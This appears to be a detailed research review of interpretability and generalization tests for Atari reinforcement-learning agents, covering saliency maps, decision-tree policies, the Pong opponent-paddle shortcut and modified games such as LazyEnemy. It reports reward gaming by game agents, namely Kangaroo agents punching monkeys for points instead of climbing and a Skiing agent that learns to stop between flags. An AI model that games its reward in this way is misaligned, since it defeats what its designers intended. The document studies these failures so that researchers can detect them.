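Atrey and colleagues concluded from the three experiments that saliency maps are "an exploratory tool" for suggesting hypotheses and cannot explain an agent's behaviour without other evidence. But an explanation can fail either because the map misrepresents the network or because a person misinterprets an accurate map.

If a Breakout agent always digs on the left and its value estimate depends only on the left corner of the wall, a perturbation map of that estimate will be bright on a tunnel on the left and dim on one on the right. Both maps are correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the first that the agent recognises tunnels.

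The Breakout experiment fits this account well. It is evidence against the claim that the network detects what humans call a tunnel, but not evidence that the maps misrepresented the network. The enemy experiment likewise refutes an explanation based on distance.

An object map measures what happens when the score's digits disappear, but in the score experiment the researchers replaced them with other digits. A network can respond very differently to a missing number and a wrong one, so a brighter area on the map does not mean that every change there will do more damage.

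These results support the advice to treat saliency maps as exploratory, but they do not show how accurately the maps represent the network, which requires a different kind of test.

### Testing the maps themselves

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five methods on DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. As a sanity check, they first replaced each network's learned parameters with random ones, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the agent's decision. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change as the parameters are replaced.

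Most methods passed, but the maps from Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method changed little when the output layer became random. Huber and colleagues traced this to how the method adds up changes across all actions, as in the worked example above. When they measured only the change for the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the output layer.

They then tested whether the brightest pixels in the saliency maps influenced the agent. They covered the whole picture, uncovered 84 pixels at a time from the brightest down, and recorded how quickly the network's original output returned. They ran the test once with black covering and once with random noise. Each time, they measured the value of the chosen action and its advantage, which is how much that value exceeds the overall value of the agent's situation.

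No method did best in every test. When pixels were covered in black, a method called SARFA, which measures changes specific to the chosen action, scored 1.7 for advantage on Ms. Pac-Man, against 0.06 for a map of random numbers. When they were covered with noise, it scored −0.74, below the random map's −0.22. SARFA did much better on the noise test when it also used noise to make its maps, but then it lost its lead on the black test. A map therefore shows how sensitive the network is to one way of hiding pixels, which may not match its sensitivity to another.

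Huber and colleagues also found that none of the SARFA maps they examined marked the displayed score, while the other methods regularly did. The score is a good indicator of how well a game is going, so it can affect the value estimate without affecting the next move. This may partly explain why the score was so bright in the Amidar maps, although the drop in reward shows that it affected the agent's actions there too.

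Covering or removing the supposedly important features is still a common way to judge an explanation, according to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Another approach is to compare maps with human attention. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for several Atari games, including Freeway, where the agent's map consistently marks the chicken and most of the cars. But a map that matches human attention is not necessarily accurate, because the agent may play differently from people.

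### Tests with a known answer

The most direct way to check a saliency map is to test it on a system whose workings are already known. Greydanus and colleagues did this by adding "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. They trained one set of agents to copy an expert agent, with hint pixels that showed the expert's probable move, and a control set with random hint pixels. Both sets scored at least as well as the human reference, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The two sets' saliency maps clearly differed, because only the first set depended on the hints.

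This was an easy test because the hints were in a fixed place and revealed the answer. A bright spot on them left little room for interpretation, unlike one on a tunnel in Breakout.

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, propose using the Atari console as the known system. They rebuilt the whole machine in two versions that reproduce its memory and pictures exactly on 64 games, and made it possible to calculate gradients through the machine. A researcher can then compare a saliency map with the actual path from the joystick to the screen.

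Their first example is a saliency map that really is wrong. In Space Invaders, pushing the joystick right moves the player's cannon to the right. The cannon's position is a whole number, and an ordinary gradient cannot pass through the step that uses this number to place the cannon. The gradient is therefore zero, so the map would show the joystick having no effect on the screen. When the researchers replaced that step with a smooth approximation, all the saliency fell on the cannon, as it should.

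The example concerns the console's program, not a trained agent, whose network usually has far fewer such jumps. Maier and colleagues write that their system is not yet a benchmark, and they do not use it to rank saliency methods. One of their stated aims is to extend it to learned agents.

### Do maps help people understand an agent?

Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of which relied on the hint pixels. After watching the ordinary videos, 35.5% correctly picked the control agent as having the more robust strategy, and 58.1% did after watching the same videos with saliency maps. About four in ten still chose the wrong agent or could not tell, even though relying on the hints was an obvious flaw once noticed. All the students saw the ordinary videos first, so some of the improvement may have come from watching the agents twice.

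In a harder task, Iyer and colleagues showed 40 people clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man and asked which way it would go next. Half then saw three object maps and the other half saw the matching screenshots. The group that saw the maps was right 58.0% of the time and the group that saw the screenshots 56.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Results differed widely between scenes, which the averages don't show. In one scene, the agent could go left towards a cherry or continue down towards some dots. Of the people with screenshots, 75% expected it to go for the cherry, while 60% of those with maps correctly predicted that it would go down, because the dots were dark on the map. In another scene, the people with screenshots did better. The maps seem most useful when an agent's priorities differ from a person's, but they don't show the walls or what each object is, which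 people also need to know to predict a move.

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) replaces the heat map with an altered scene in which the agent would choose a different action. If an agent avoids the shortest path to a pill, for example, the program might generate a nearly identical scene with a ghost removed, in which the agent takes that path. In a user study, this method helped people identify the strategies of different Ms. Pac-Man agents better than the other counterfactual methods tested. However, a neural network generates the scenes, so they may not match any possible game state. In a controllable game, a researcher could remove the ghost from the game and check whether the agent then takes the shortest path.

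### Can a map predict which agents will fail?

The newest results are more encouraging about using saliency maps to diagnose agents. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) used a method that divides the network's output among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, back to the pixels. They added up the saliency of each object's pixels and averaged it over 50 pictures to find the share of saliency on the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score. They tracked these shares throughout training.

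They trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. For A2C and PPO, the bricks ended up with about 20% of the saliency. For DQN and QR-DQN, a variant that estimates the whole range of possible rewards, the share was about 60%. The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and calculated

Δr = (score in the changed game − normal score) / normal score

A value of 0 means no change, and −1 means the agent scored nothing. DQN and QR-DQN came close to −1 during training, while A2C and PPO stayed around 0. Changing the displayed score and the colour of the wall above it affected a similar number of pixels but made no measurable difference to any of the four agents.

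Ordinary scores would not have revealed this weakness, because QR-DQN normally scored about 400, much the same as A2C and PPO. The difference in saliency on the bricks also appeared in maps made with three other methods, so it does not depend on the faults of one method.

In a second experiment, Beylier and colleagues trained A2C agents on versions of Pong with two balls. They then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which the agents could reach only one ball. The agents usually went for the ball that had been more salient, even when the researchers swapped the balls' colours. Some agents went for a ball that had never earned them any reward, as the saliency maps had suggested they would.

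Each of these experiments follows the saliency map with a test of behaviour, as Atrey and colleagues recommend. The experiments also require less interpretation of the maps. Predicting that an agent will fail when the bricks change colour assumes only that its network depends on how the bricks look, not that it has any concept of a tunnel.

The Breakout result still comes from comparing two families of algorithms. DQN and QR-DQN differ from A2C and PPO in other ways, such as by learning from stored past play, and one of these differences could cause both the high saliency on bricks and the sensitivity to colour. A stronger test would compare agents trained with the same algorithm and check whether those with higher saliency on the bricks lose more points.

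Beylier and colleagues also point out that their method needs a list of objects chosen in advance and can miss relations between them, such as distance and speed. In Amidar, the method could show how much the network depends on each enemy, but a researcher would still have to move the enemies to find out whether their distance matters.

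## Pong and Kangaroo: reading a policy as a decision tree

A saliency map can show that an agent's choices depend on an object, but not how the agent uses it. A decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the game that ends in an action, can show both, because a person can trace each move back to the answers that led to it. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained Atari agents and converted their policies into trees. One tree showed that a Pong agent was following the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball.

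### From the screen to a tree

The researchers called their agents SCoBots, short for successive concept bottleneck agents. The idea comes from image classification. A concept bottleneck model first describes an image with a list of properties that people have named, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape. It then predicts the species using only that list, which is the bottleneck. This lets a person check or correct the information behind the prediction.

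In a game, the right move usually depends on how objects are placed relative to each other. SCoBots therefore have a second bottleneck, a list of relations between objects. Building one takes four steps:

1. **Extract the objects.** OCAtari reads the emulator's memory and lists each object's type, size, colour, orientation, current position and previous position.
2. **Compute relations.** Fixed formulas turn this list into numbers such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
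3. **Train a small network.** PPO trains a network with two layers of 64 units to choose actions from these numbers.
4. **Distil the network into a tree.** An algorithm called VIPER fits a decision tree that imitates the network.

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, uses the network as a teacher. It records the teacher's actions during play and fits a decision tree to them. The tree then plays the game, and its mistakes lead it into states that the teacher would have avoided. VIPER looks up what the teacher would do in those states, adds these actions to its data and fits a new tree, giving more weight to states where a wrong move would lose more reward. After several rounds, it keeps the best tree.

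Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots for 20 million frames on each of nine games, with three seeds per game. In Pong, an episode ends when one side has 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. SCoBots averaged 17.2, compared with 16.4 for agents trained on pixels with the same algorithm. The researchers report that SCoBots did at least as well as the pixel agents in all nine games. But some of those pixel agents were weak. In Kangaroo they averaged 790 points, whereas PPO agents that the team trained under older emulator settings averaged 13,297.

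### One decision in Pong

The questions in a tree can be easy to understand. In Skiing, the player steers downhill between pairs of flags. At one moment, the tree's output was to go right because the signed horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag was more than 15 pixels. This makes sense, since the skier has to pass to the right of that flag.

In Pong, the tree's decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the opponent's paddle is 80 pixels from the top of the screen, the agent's paddle is at 110 and the ball is at 84. The agent's paddle is lower than the opponent's, so the tree moves it up, which happens to bring it closer to the ball. If the ball were at 150 instead, a path that compares only the paddles would still move the agent's paddle up, away from the ball.

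The rule works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a short delay. To measure how closely the two move together, Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the paddle and ball every ten frames. The Pearson correlation was 99.6%, and the Spearman and Kendall rank correlations were 99.5% and 96.4%.

A rough calculation shows how useful this is to an agent. The ball's height varies over about 156 pixels. If it spends equal time at every height, its standard deviation is 156 / √12 ≈ 45 pixels. Estimating the ball's height from the opponent's paddle would then leave a typical error of

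45 × √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 4 pixels

The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so centring it on the estimated height would usually return the ball. The estimate is poor when the opponent misses, but by then the agent has won the point.

Delfosse and colleagues suggest that agents prefer the paddle as a cue because the ball flickers on the screen. That could explain the preference in a pixel agent, but it is less convincing for SCoBots, which get object positions from the game's memory.

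### Hiding the opponent, then freezing it

An agent that relies on the opponent's paddle should fail when the paddle is hidden. The researchers tested this with a HackAtari version of Pong called NoEnemy, in which the opponent is invisible but still plays. Without further training, the SCoBots and the PPO pixel agents fell to the level of random play. DQN agents had similar drops.

The NoEnemy result does not prove that the pixel agents used the enemy's paddle to find the ball. The agents had never seen a Pong screen with only one paddle, so the unfamiliar picture alone might have disrupted their networks.

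A second version, LazyEnemy, keeps the opponent visible. The opponent moves normally until it returns the ball, then stands still until the agent hits the ball back. To create this version, HackAtari checks which way the ball is moving and overwrites the byte that controls the opponent's height. In condensed form, it does this at every step:

```
if ball_speed_x > 0:               # ball is moving towards the agent
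    memory[21] = opponent_height   # put the opponent back where it was
else:                              # ball is moving towards the opponent
    opponent_height = memory[21]   # let it move and save its height
```

Blüml and colleagues tested several kinds of agent on LazyEnemy. They had either trained the agents on normal Pong themselves or obtained copies already trained on it. The table shows the agents' average scores over the middle half of the episodes. C51, i-DQN and M-DQN are variants of DQN, and the agent with object masks sees pictures with the background removed.

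| Agent | Normal Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| PPO with object masks | 18 | 12 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| Random play | −21 | −21 |

The drops do not indicate that LazyEnemy is harder. In the original HackAtari experiments by Delfosse and colleagues, PPO agents fell from 16.0 in normal Pong to −12.6 on LazyEnemy, but PPO agents trained on LazyEnemy reached 18.1. People did about equally well on both versions, scoring −13.7 and −12.2.

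LazyEnemy is better evidence of a shortcut than NoEnemy because every object stays on the screen and looks the same. But it still produces some unfamiliar frames, because the ball ends up far above or below the opponent's paddle whenever the opponent returns it at a steep angle, which seldom happens in normal Pong.

The agent's movements could help settle the matter. If it uses the opponent to locate the ball, it should move its paddle to the height of the motionless opponent and stay there. If the picture merely confuses it, it has no reason to stop at that height. However, both teams report scores but not where the agents moved their paddles.

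The scores also suggest that the agents had some ability to play. An average of −12.6 means that the PPO agents won roughly eight points per game, while random play won about one. They may have won some of these points because the ball happened to arrive near the opponent's height, and they may also have been able to follow the ball to some extent.

Not every agent that learns from pictures depends heavily on the opponent. IMPALA lost only three points, and the PPO agents with object masks lost six. The reason for IMPALA's small drop is unclear, because it used a different algorithm and a larger network than the others and was a weaker player to begin with.

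### Does the tree explain the pixel agents?

The Pong tree imitates a network that was given distances and speeds. The pixel agents are different networks, and VIPER was not used to copy them. For these agents, the tree is only the source of a hypothesis, which was then tested with NoEnemy and LazyEnemy.

The tests support the hypothesis that most of the pixel agents depend on the opponent, but they do not show that these agents follow the same rule as the tree. For instance, a pixel agent might combine the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, and play badly when the two differ.

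Saliency maps fit this possibility, since they marked the ball and both paddles as important for both PPO and DQN. Delfosse and colleagues argue that the maps were misleading because they suggested that the agents had sensible reasons for their moves. But the maps did mark the opponent's paddle. They could not show whether an agent was using that paddle to find the ball or trying to hit the ball past it, and people naturally assumed the second. If the maps were also right that the ball mattered, the pixel agents differ from the tree, which largely ignores the ball.

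A more direct approach would be to distil the pixel agent itself. A researcher could record its actions with OCAtari's list of objects, fit a tree to those records, and check how often the tree and the agent choose the same move. The check would have to include LazyEnemy, because a tree that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent would make nearly all the same moves in normal Pong.

### Removing the shortcut

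With a concept bottleneck, a person can remove an object from the list and retrain the agent. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent and some features they considered irrelevant, such as colours. The retrained SCoBots averaged 17.5 in normal Pong, about the same as before, and could also play NoEnemy.

Their success on NoEnemy is no surprise, because they never receive the opponent's position and hiding it does not change their input. Their score in normal Pong is more informative. It shows that an agent can win easily without knowing where the opponent is, by playing steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach, so the original agents did not need the shortcut.

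The researchers also tried leaving the opponent in the list and adding a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. They report that these agents did not rely on the opponent either. The extra reward has another benefit, because points are rare early in training. The researchers estimate that a winning shot has to come off the outer three pixels at either end of the paddle, and that the opponent still returns 22% of these shots. A random attempt therefore succeeds with a probability of about

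(6 / 156) × 0.78 ≈ 0.03

This means about 33 attempts per point. At about 60 steps per attempt, a beginner would need roughly 2,000 steps to win its first point, and a random agent took 2,230 on average. With the added reward, an agent at the start of training won a point about every 820 steps.

### Good play with a poor model of the ball

Another group of agents seems less likely to have missed how the ball moves, because they learn to predict it. They train a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next from past events and the agent's actions, and practise inside it as well as learning from the real game. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* examines five such agents.

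The researchers trained each agent, froze its world model and connected it to an outside PPO policy trained in real Pong. The policy chose actions, and the model generated the pictures that followed. All five models made obvious mistakes. The ball vanished in DreamerV3's model, and the player's paddle vanished in DIAMOND's. Simulus's model reversed the ball's direction for no reason, and STORM's did not respond properly to the policy's actions.

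The researchers then trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model and tested it in the real game.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the five original agents won easily, but no new policy trained using the models could win. Each result comes from one training seed and 20 test episodes, but the differences are large. Four of the agents also went through the same test on 26 Atari games, and for each agent the new policy did worse than the original on at least 22 games.

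The researchers suggest that a world model can be useful in training without being accurate in general. It only has to be roughly right about the situations the current policy reaches, and new data from the real game keeps correcting it. To test this, they froze the models partway through training and let the policies continue learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, as expected. TWISTER was less affected and Simulus did not decline, so constant correction can explain only part of the gap.

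The models' trouble with the ball has a simpler possible cause. The ball covers so few pixels that a model can leave it out and still predict almost the whole picture correctly. The researchers therefore added a penalty for errors in the ball's part of the picture:

L = Σₚ mₚ(xₚ − x̂ₚ)² / max(1, Σₚ mₚ)

Here xₚ is the true value of pixel p, x̂ₚ is the predicted value, and mₚ is 1 for pixels that belong to the ball and 0 for all others. Dividing by the number of ball pixels keeps the penalty from shrinking just because the ball is small. In a separate experiment with three seeds, the penalty raised the scores of policies trained in four of the five models by 6 to 12 points. The policy trained in STORM stayed at −21, and none of the other policies averaged above zero.

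These results concern what the models learned, and they do not reveal which cues the original policies used. Running those policies on LazyEnemy would show whether they also depend on the opponent.

### Kangaroo: a reward that misses the aim

In Pong, the reward matches the aim of the game, but the agent uses the wrong cue to earn it. In Kangaroo, the problem is the reward. The aim is to reach the joey on the top floor, but the player also earns points for punching monkeys, and agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch them. Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys led to scores 4.5 times as high as pursuing the goal stated in the manual.

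An agent that punches monkeys is doing what its training rewards. It may detect the ladders and the joey correctly. Watching the agent is enough to discover the problem, without changing the game, and the remedy is to change the reward.

Delfosse and colleagues gave SCoBots an extra reward for moving along the route to the joey. The floors are numbered from 0 at the top to 3 at the bottom. If the kangaroo moves Δx pixels to the right and Δy pixels down in one step, the extra reward is

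- Δx − Δy/5 on floors 1 and 3
- −Δx − Δy/5 on floors 0 and 2

On the bottom floor, the agent earns a reward of 10 for walking ten pixels to the right and 2 for climbing ten pixels. Walking back takes away the reward it gained, so it cannot collect reward by pacing back and forth.

SCoBots with this extra reward reached a level-completion score of 100%, while the pixel agents and the SCoBots without it did not complete the level. The reward therefore changed what the agents did, but this result doesn't show that they learned to look for the joey. The reward formula doesn't include the joey and instead rewards walking in a particular direction on each floor, so JAXtari's versions with moved ladders would be a good test of what the agents learned.

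SCoBots with the extra reward averaged 4,050 points, while those without it averaged 2,777, so the agents that stayed to punch the monkeys would have scored more by climbing. This complicates the claim that agents ignore the joey because punching scores more points. Punching can score far more than 4,050 after longer training, but these agents had not reached that level.

Part of the problem is that an agent rarely reaches the joey by chance, so it has little opportunity to learn that doing so earns points. A better-balanced reward would not help an agent that never gets that far. In the HackAtari experiments, PPO agents trained in a version without monkeys or coconuts still scored zero, but those that also started on a randomly chosen floor learned to reach the joey.

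Adding a reward can also create a new mismatch. In Skiing, Delfosse and colleagues first rewarded the agent according to its horizontal distance from the next two flags, to encourage skiing between them. The agent instead learned to stop between the flags and stay there. The researchers then added a reward for speed, and the agent finished with an average score of −6,530. They describe this as reaching human scores, but random play scores −17,098 and the human reference is −4,336, so the agent reached about 83% on the human-normalised scale.

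### What a tree can leave out

A SCoBot's tree can use only the objects and relations that someone has given it. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player must find a way through a maze, but none of the listed distances or speeds describes where the walls are. Delfosse and colleagues name mazes as a limitation of their method.

The choice of relations matters more for the tree than for the network it imitates. Each test in such a tree compares one number with a fixed threshold. A tree given only the heights of the two paddles would need many tests of each height to determine which is higher, but one test is enough if the list includes the difference between the heights. Removing the relations lowered the trees' scores in six of the nine games, but clearly affected the networks only in Seaquest.

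People can also remove useful features. In Boxing, the researchers left out several features, including each object's previous position, and the average score fell from 97.1 to 69.0.

OCAtari's object data are nearly perfect. To imitate a less reliable source, the researchers removed 5% of objects from the list and added random errors to the positions, with a standard deviation of three pixels. The networks learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. This test used the networks, so it does not show how well the trees would work with less reliable data.

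Distillation may lose information too. A tree can score as well as its teacher network and still choose different moves in rare states, so using it to explain the teacher risks a wrong explanation. This risk doesn't arise when the tree itself plays the game, as in a SCoBot, because the path it follows shows exactly how it chose a move.

Even an exact account of a policy can be hard to follow, because one path through the tree explains a single move and the whole tree may contain a great many paths. Delfosse and colleagues suggest exploring shallower trees in future work.

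### Repairing rules without retraining

Removing the opponent from a SCoBot's inputs requires retraining the agent. *Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) stores the policy as a collection of executable rules, so that one rule can be repaired without changing the others. The paper tests this approach on text-based tasks and simulated robots instead of Atari games.

In one of their examples, a household agent carries an object to a closed cabinet and keeps trying to put it inside. A language model reads the record of this failure and proposes a new rule: if the agent is holding the right object at the right container, and the container is closed, open it. An ordinary program checks that the rule has a valid form. The system then runs the agent again and keeps the rule only if two conditions hold:

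- The agent succeeds more often on the tasks the rule is meant to fix, or succeeds equally often but does better on another measure chosen in advance, such as the number of invalid actions.
- The agent does no worse on a set of protected tasks.

The language model works only between trials. During a task, a fixed program applies the rules and records which ones led to each action.

Cao and colleagues started with no task rules on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and added 13 rules in three rounds.

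| Round | What the new rules handle | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picking up and placing objects | 0 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
| 2 | Using a light | 0 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| 3 | Cleaning, heating and cooling | 0 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

Success on the tasks solved in earlier rounds did not fall. The three groups total 134 tasks, the same number as the ALFWorld evaluation, so new tasks would test the finished rules better.

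Like SCoBots, Kintsugi needs a structured description of the objects and a ready-made set of actions or skills, and it does not explain an existing neural network. Its checks can also miss a flawed rule if the tasks they include don't expose the flaw. In normal Pong, a rule that follows the opponent's paddle would win games and could pass both conditions. The checks would catch it only if someone had thought to include a game like LazyEnemy among the protected tasks, along with a rule that could already play it.

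## Games made easier: people improve and agents fail

Most agents play badly in LazyEnemy, the version of Pong in which the opponent stands still after each return, but people do not. Blüml and colleagues looked for the same contrast in 17 Atari games. They changed each game in ways meant not to make it harder, then tested agents trained only on the original. The agents often scored much lower, while people's average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games they played.

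Blüml and colleagues took this as evidence that deep reinforcement learning agents rely on shortcuts in many games. The drops are large, and a later experiment with rebuilt games also found them. But some drops may not reveal a shortcut, because an agent can also lose points when the change removes the objects it used to score from, or when the screen no longer looks like anything it trained on.

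### Why test agents on easier games?

A drop in score on a changed game may only mean that the game has become harder. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) tested DQN agents on the alternative modes that the original programmers built into many Atari cartridges. These modes change such things as the traffic in Freeway. Agents trained in one mode generally did poorly in the others, although the modes look much alike. But the modes also differ in difficulty, so a low score does not show how much of the problem lies with the agent.

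Blüml and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity by choosing changes that a competent player should welcome or barely notice:

- **Freeway, stopped cars:** the cars stay on the screen but do not move, so the chicken can cross safely.
- **Kangaroo, no dangers:** the monkeys and the falling coconuts are gone, leaving only the climb to the joey.
- **Frostbite, static ice:** the ice floes stay in place, which makes them easier to land on.
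- **Space Invaders, shifted shields:** the three shields sit one or three pixels away from their usual places.

The shifted shields are the subtlest of these changes. An Atari picture is 160 pixels wide, and the usual set-up shrinks it to 84. A one-pixel shift therefore moves the shields about half a pixel in the picture the agent receives, and a three-pixel shift moves them about 1.6 pixels. The rules stay the same, and a person might not notice the difference.

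The researchers also tested people to check whether the changes made the games easier. If people do at least as well on a changed game, an agent's worse performance cannot be due to the game becoming harder for humans.

### Agents, players and the measure of change

The agents included DQN and its variants C51 and i-DQN, as well as PPO, IMPALA and several object-centric agents. Each agent played 30 episodes of each game. For the human comparison, 160 people completed an online study. The researchers kept 128 people's results, although they also give the number of participants as 134. If each person played one game, each game had eight or nine players.

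To compare games with different scoring, the researchers calculated the performance change, which Delfosse and colleagues also use in JAXtari:

PC = [(S_mod − R_mod) − (S_org − R_org)] / |S_org − R_org|

S_org and S_mod are the player's scores in the original and modified games, and R_org and R_mod are the scores of random play in each. A value of 0 means the player's lead over random play stayed the same, and −1 means the lead disappeared.

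In Pong, for example, DQN scored 19 in the normal game and −15 on LazyEnemy, while random play scored −21 in both. DQN's lead over random play fell from 40 points to 6, so its performance change was (6 − 40) / 40 = −0.85. IMPALA's lead fell from 30 points to 27, a change of −0.10.

Because the measure is relative to a player's own starting score, weak players have more room to improve. A Pong agent that already averages 20 points can gain at most one more, for a performance change of about +0.02. The people in the earlier HackAtari experiments averaged −13.7. If they had learned to win every game 21–0, their performance change would have been almost +4.8. Strong agents could therefore hardly have matched people's gains in such games. This limit does not explain why the agents got worse, though, since an agent that kept playing equally well would have had a performance change of about 0.

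### What happened to the scores

People did worse only on Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. If the changes had made no difference and people were equally likely to do better or worse on each game, the chance of their doing better on at least 13 of the 15 games would be about 0.4%. The changed games as a whole were evidently not harder for people, but this count does not measure the size or reliability of the gain in any single game.

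IMPALA lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games. People improved in 13 of the games but did worse in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man, so by the researchers' standard, drops in those two games are hard to interpret. Even if both are among the ten, IMPALA lost more than half of its performance in eight games where people improved.

On average across the changed games, however, IMPALA stayed above the human level. The two results are compatible because an agent with a human-normalised score of 400% that loses 60% of its lead over random play still has 160%, provided the human and random scores stay the same. The experiment therefore shows that people adapted better to the changes, but not that they outplayed every agent afterwards.

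SCoBots, the agents that choose their moves with a decision tree over a list of objects, were less affected. Their trees lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. The losses were larger in the other six, even though these agents never had to recognise an object from pixels. A list of objects protects an agent from changes in colour, but the agent can still follow the wrong object, as the Pong tree did with the opponent's paddle.

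### Retrained agents show which games became harder

Researchers can test whether a change is hard for a learning algorithm, and not only for people, by training new agents on the changed game. Delfosse and colleagues did this in their first HackAtari experiments in 2024, training PPO agents with three seeds for 10 million frames. They also tested at least three people per game, all of whom had practised on the original version. The table gives average scores for the games other than Pong.

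| Game and change | Agent trained on original, playing original | Same agent, playing changed game | Agent trained on changed game, playing it | People, original | People, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, one usable arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
| Freeway, cars side by side | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
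| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Frostbite, static ice | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |

The original agents lost points in every row, but for different reasons. In Kangaroo, removing the monkeys also removes the points that agents earn by punching them, so an agent that behaved exactly as before would score zero. The result shows that the agent had not learned to climb to the joey, but not that the change confused it.

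Similarly, in Donkey Kong the player earns points for jumping over barrels, and without barrels has to reach the top of the level to score. Delfosse and colleagues explain that PPO had not learned to reach the end of the level in either game because it had never received a reward for doing so. New agents trained without the dangers also scored zero. People succeeded because they worked out where to go, which is a different skill from coping with an altered screen.

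Ms. Pac-Man gives clearer evidence of overfitting. Agents trained in the new maze scored about as much as agents trained and tested in the old one, so the new maze was no harder for PPO. But agents trained in the old maze lost about four-fifths of their score when tested in the new one. Delfosse and colleagues concluded that these agents follow a remembered pattern and have not learned to navigate. The scores are better evidence that the agents have not learned to navigate than that they follow a remembered pattern, because an agent with no memorised route could also fail if its network responded badly to unfamiliar walls.

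In Frostbite and Space Invaders, the drop in score understates the problem. The Frostbite agent lost only 48 points when the ice stopped moving, but agents trained on static ice scored more than three times as much as it did. An agent that had learned to cross moving ice should have been able to score more when the ice was still. This failure to benefit is visible when the agent is compared with agents trained on static ice, but not when it is compared only with its own original score.

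Unlike the easier games, Boxing became harder for people when they lost the use of one arm. They scored worse, and the original agents still did better than people on the changed version. The retrained agents won comfortably with one arm, but only a player that has had the chance to adjust can do this.

Small gains in the human scores are also weak evidence that a change made a game easier. Giving every car in Freeway the same colour should not help anyone cross the road, yet people's average rose from 21.7 to 29.3. With so few players, part of that rise could be due to chance, and more of it to practice if people played the changed version after the original. Practice is a less plausible explanation in Kangaroo, where the average rose more than fivefold once the dangers were removed.

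### The same pattern in rebuilt games

JAXtari can be used to check these results because it does not overwrite an emulator's memory. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 of these games for 10 million steps with three seeds, then ran each agent ten times on every ready-made modification without further training.

Agents performed worse under most combinations of game and modification. Some of these modifications made the game simpler. Others changed only how objects looked, and in several games this was enough to make agents that learned from pixels fail. The visual changes are especially informative because they leave the best moves and the available points unchanged. An agent that fails when a car is redrawn as a bicycle relies on the car's appearance in a way the game does not require.

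Delfosse and colleagues also report that the absolute performance change, which ignores the sign, stayed well above zero. They take this to indicate consistent collapses, but the signed result is better evidence because gains and random variation between episodes also push the absolute value above zero.

The overall average is harder to interpret than the individual visual tests because the modifications have very different effects. One Breakout modification widens the paddle and another makes it tiny. In Beam Rider, one hides the upper two-thirds of the screen. Several shooting games have a modification that punishes the player for shooting, which an agent can't learn to avoid without further training. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that some modifications change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, and they recommend reporting the different kinds separately.

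The formula can also produce a large drop that doesn't reflect the agent's ability. In Enduro, the player scores by overtaking other cars, and one modification removes them all. A perfect driver and a random one would then both score zero, giving the perfect driver a performance change of −1. The measure also fails for an agent that plays the original no better than at random, because the formula then divides by zero. This could happen in Montezuma's Revenge, one of the 15 games, where PPO has great difficulty finding any reward.

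The training set-up may also have made the agents more brittle. Delfosse and colleagues switched off sticky actions, which Machado and colleagues recommend because they make memorised sequences of moves less useful. Each episode did begin with up to 30 steps of doing nothing, so the start was not always identical. Repeating the tests with sticky actions would show how much of the drop in performance depends on this choice. With existing agents, this would take little extra computing time, since testing all the modifications took about two hours on a GPU, compared with 180 hours for the main training runs.

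### Does a drop reveal a shortcut?

During training on Freeway, the cars always move. When they are stopped, each car appears in the same place in all four pictures the agent receives, which the agent has never seen before. People find this version easier, but it may be further from the network's training data than a version with faster traffic. Human scores can show that the changed game is not hard for people, but they cannot rule out that the agent fails because the pictures are unfamiliar to it.

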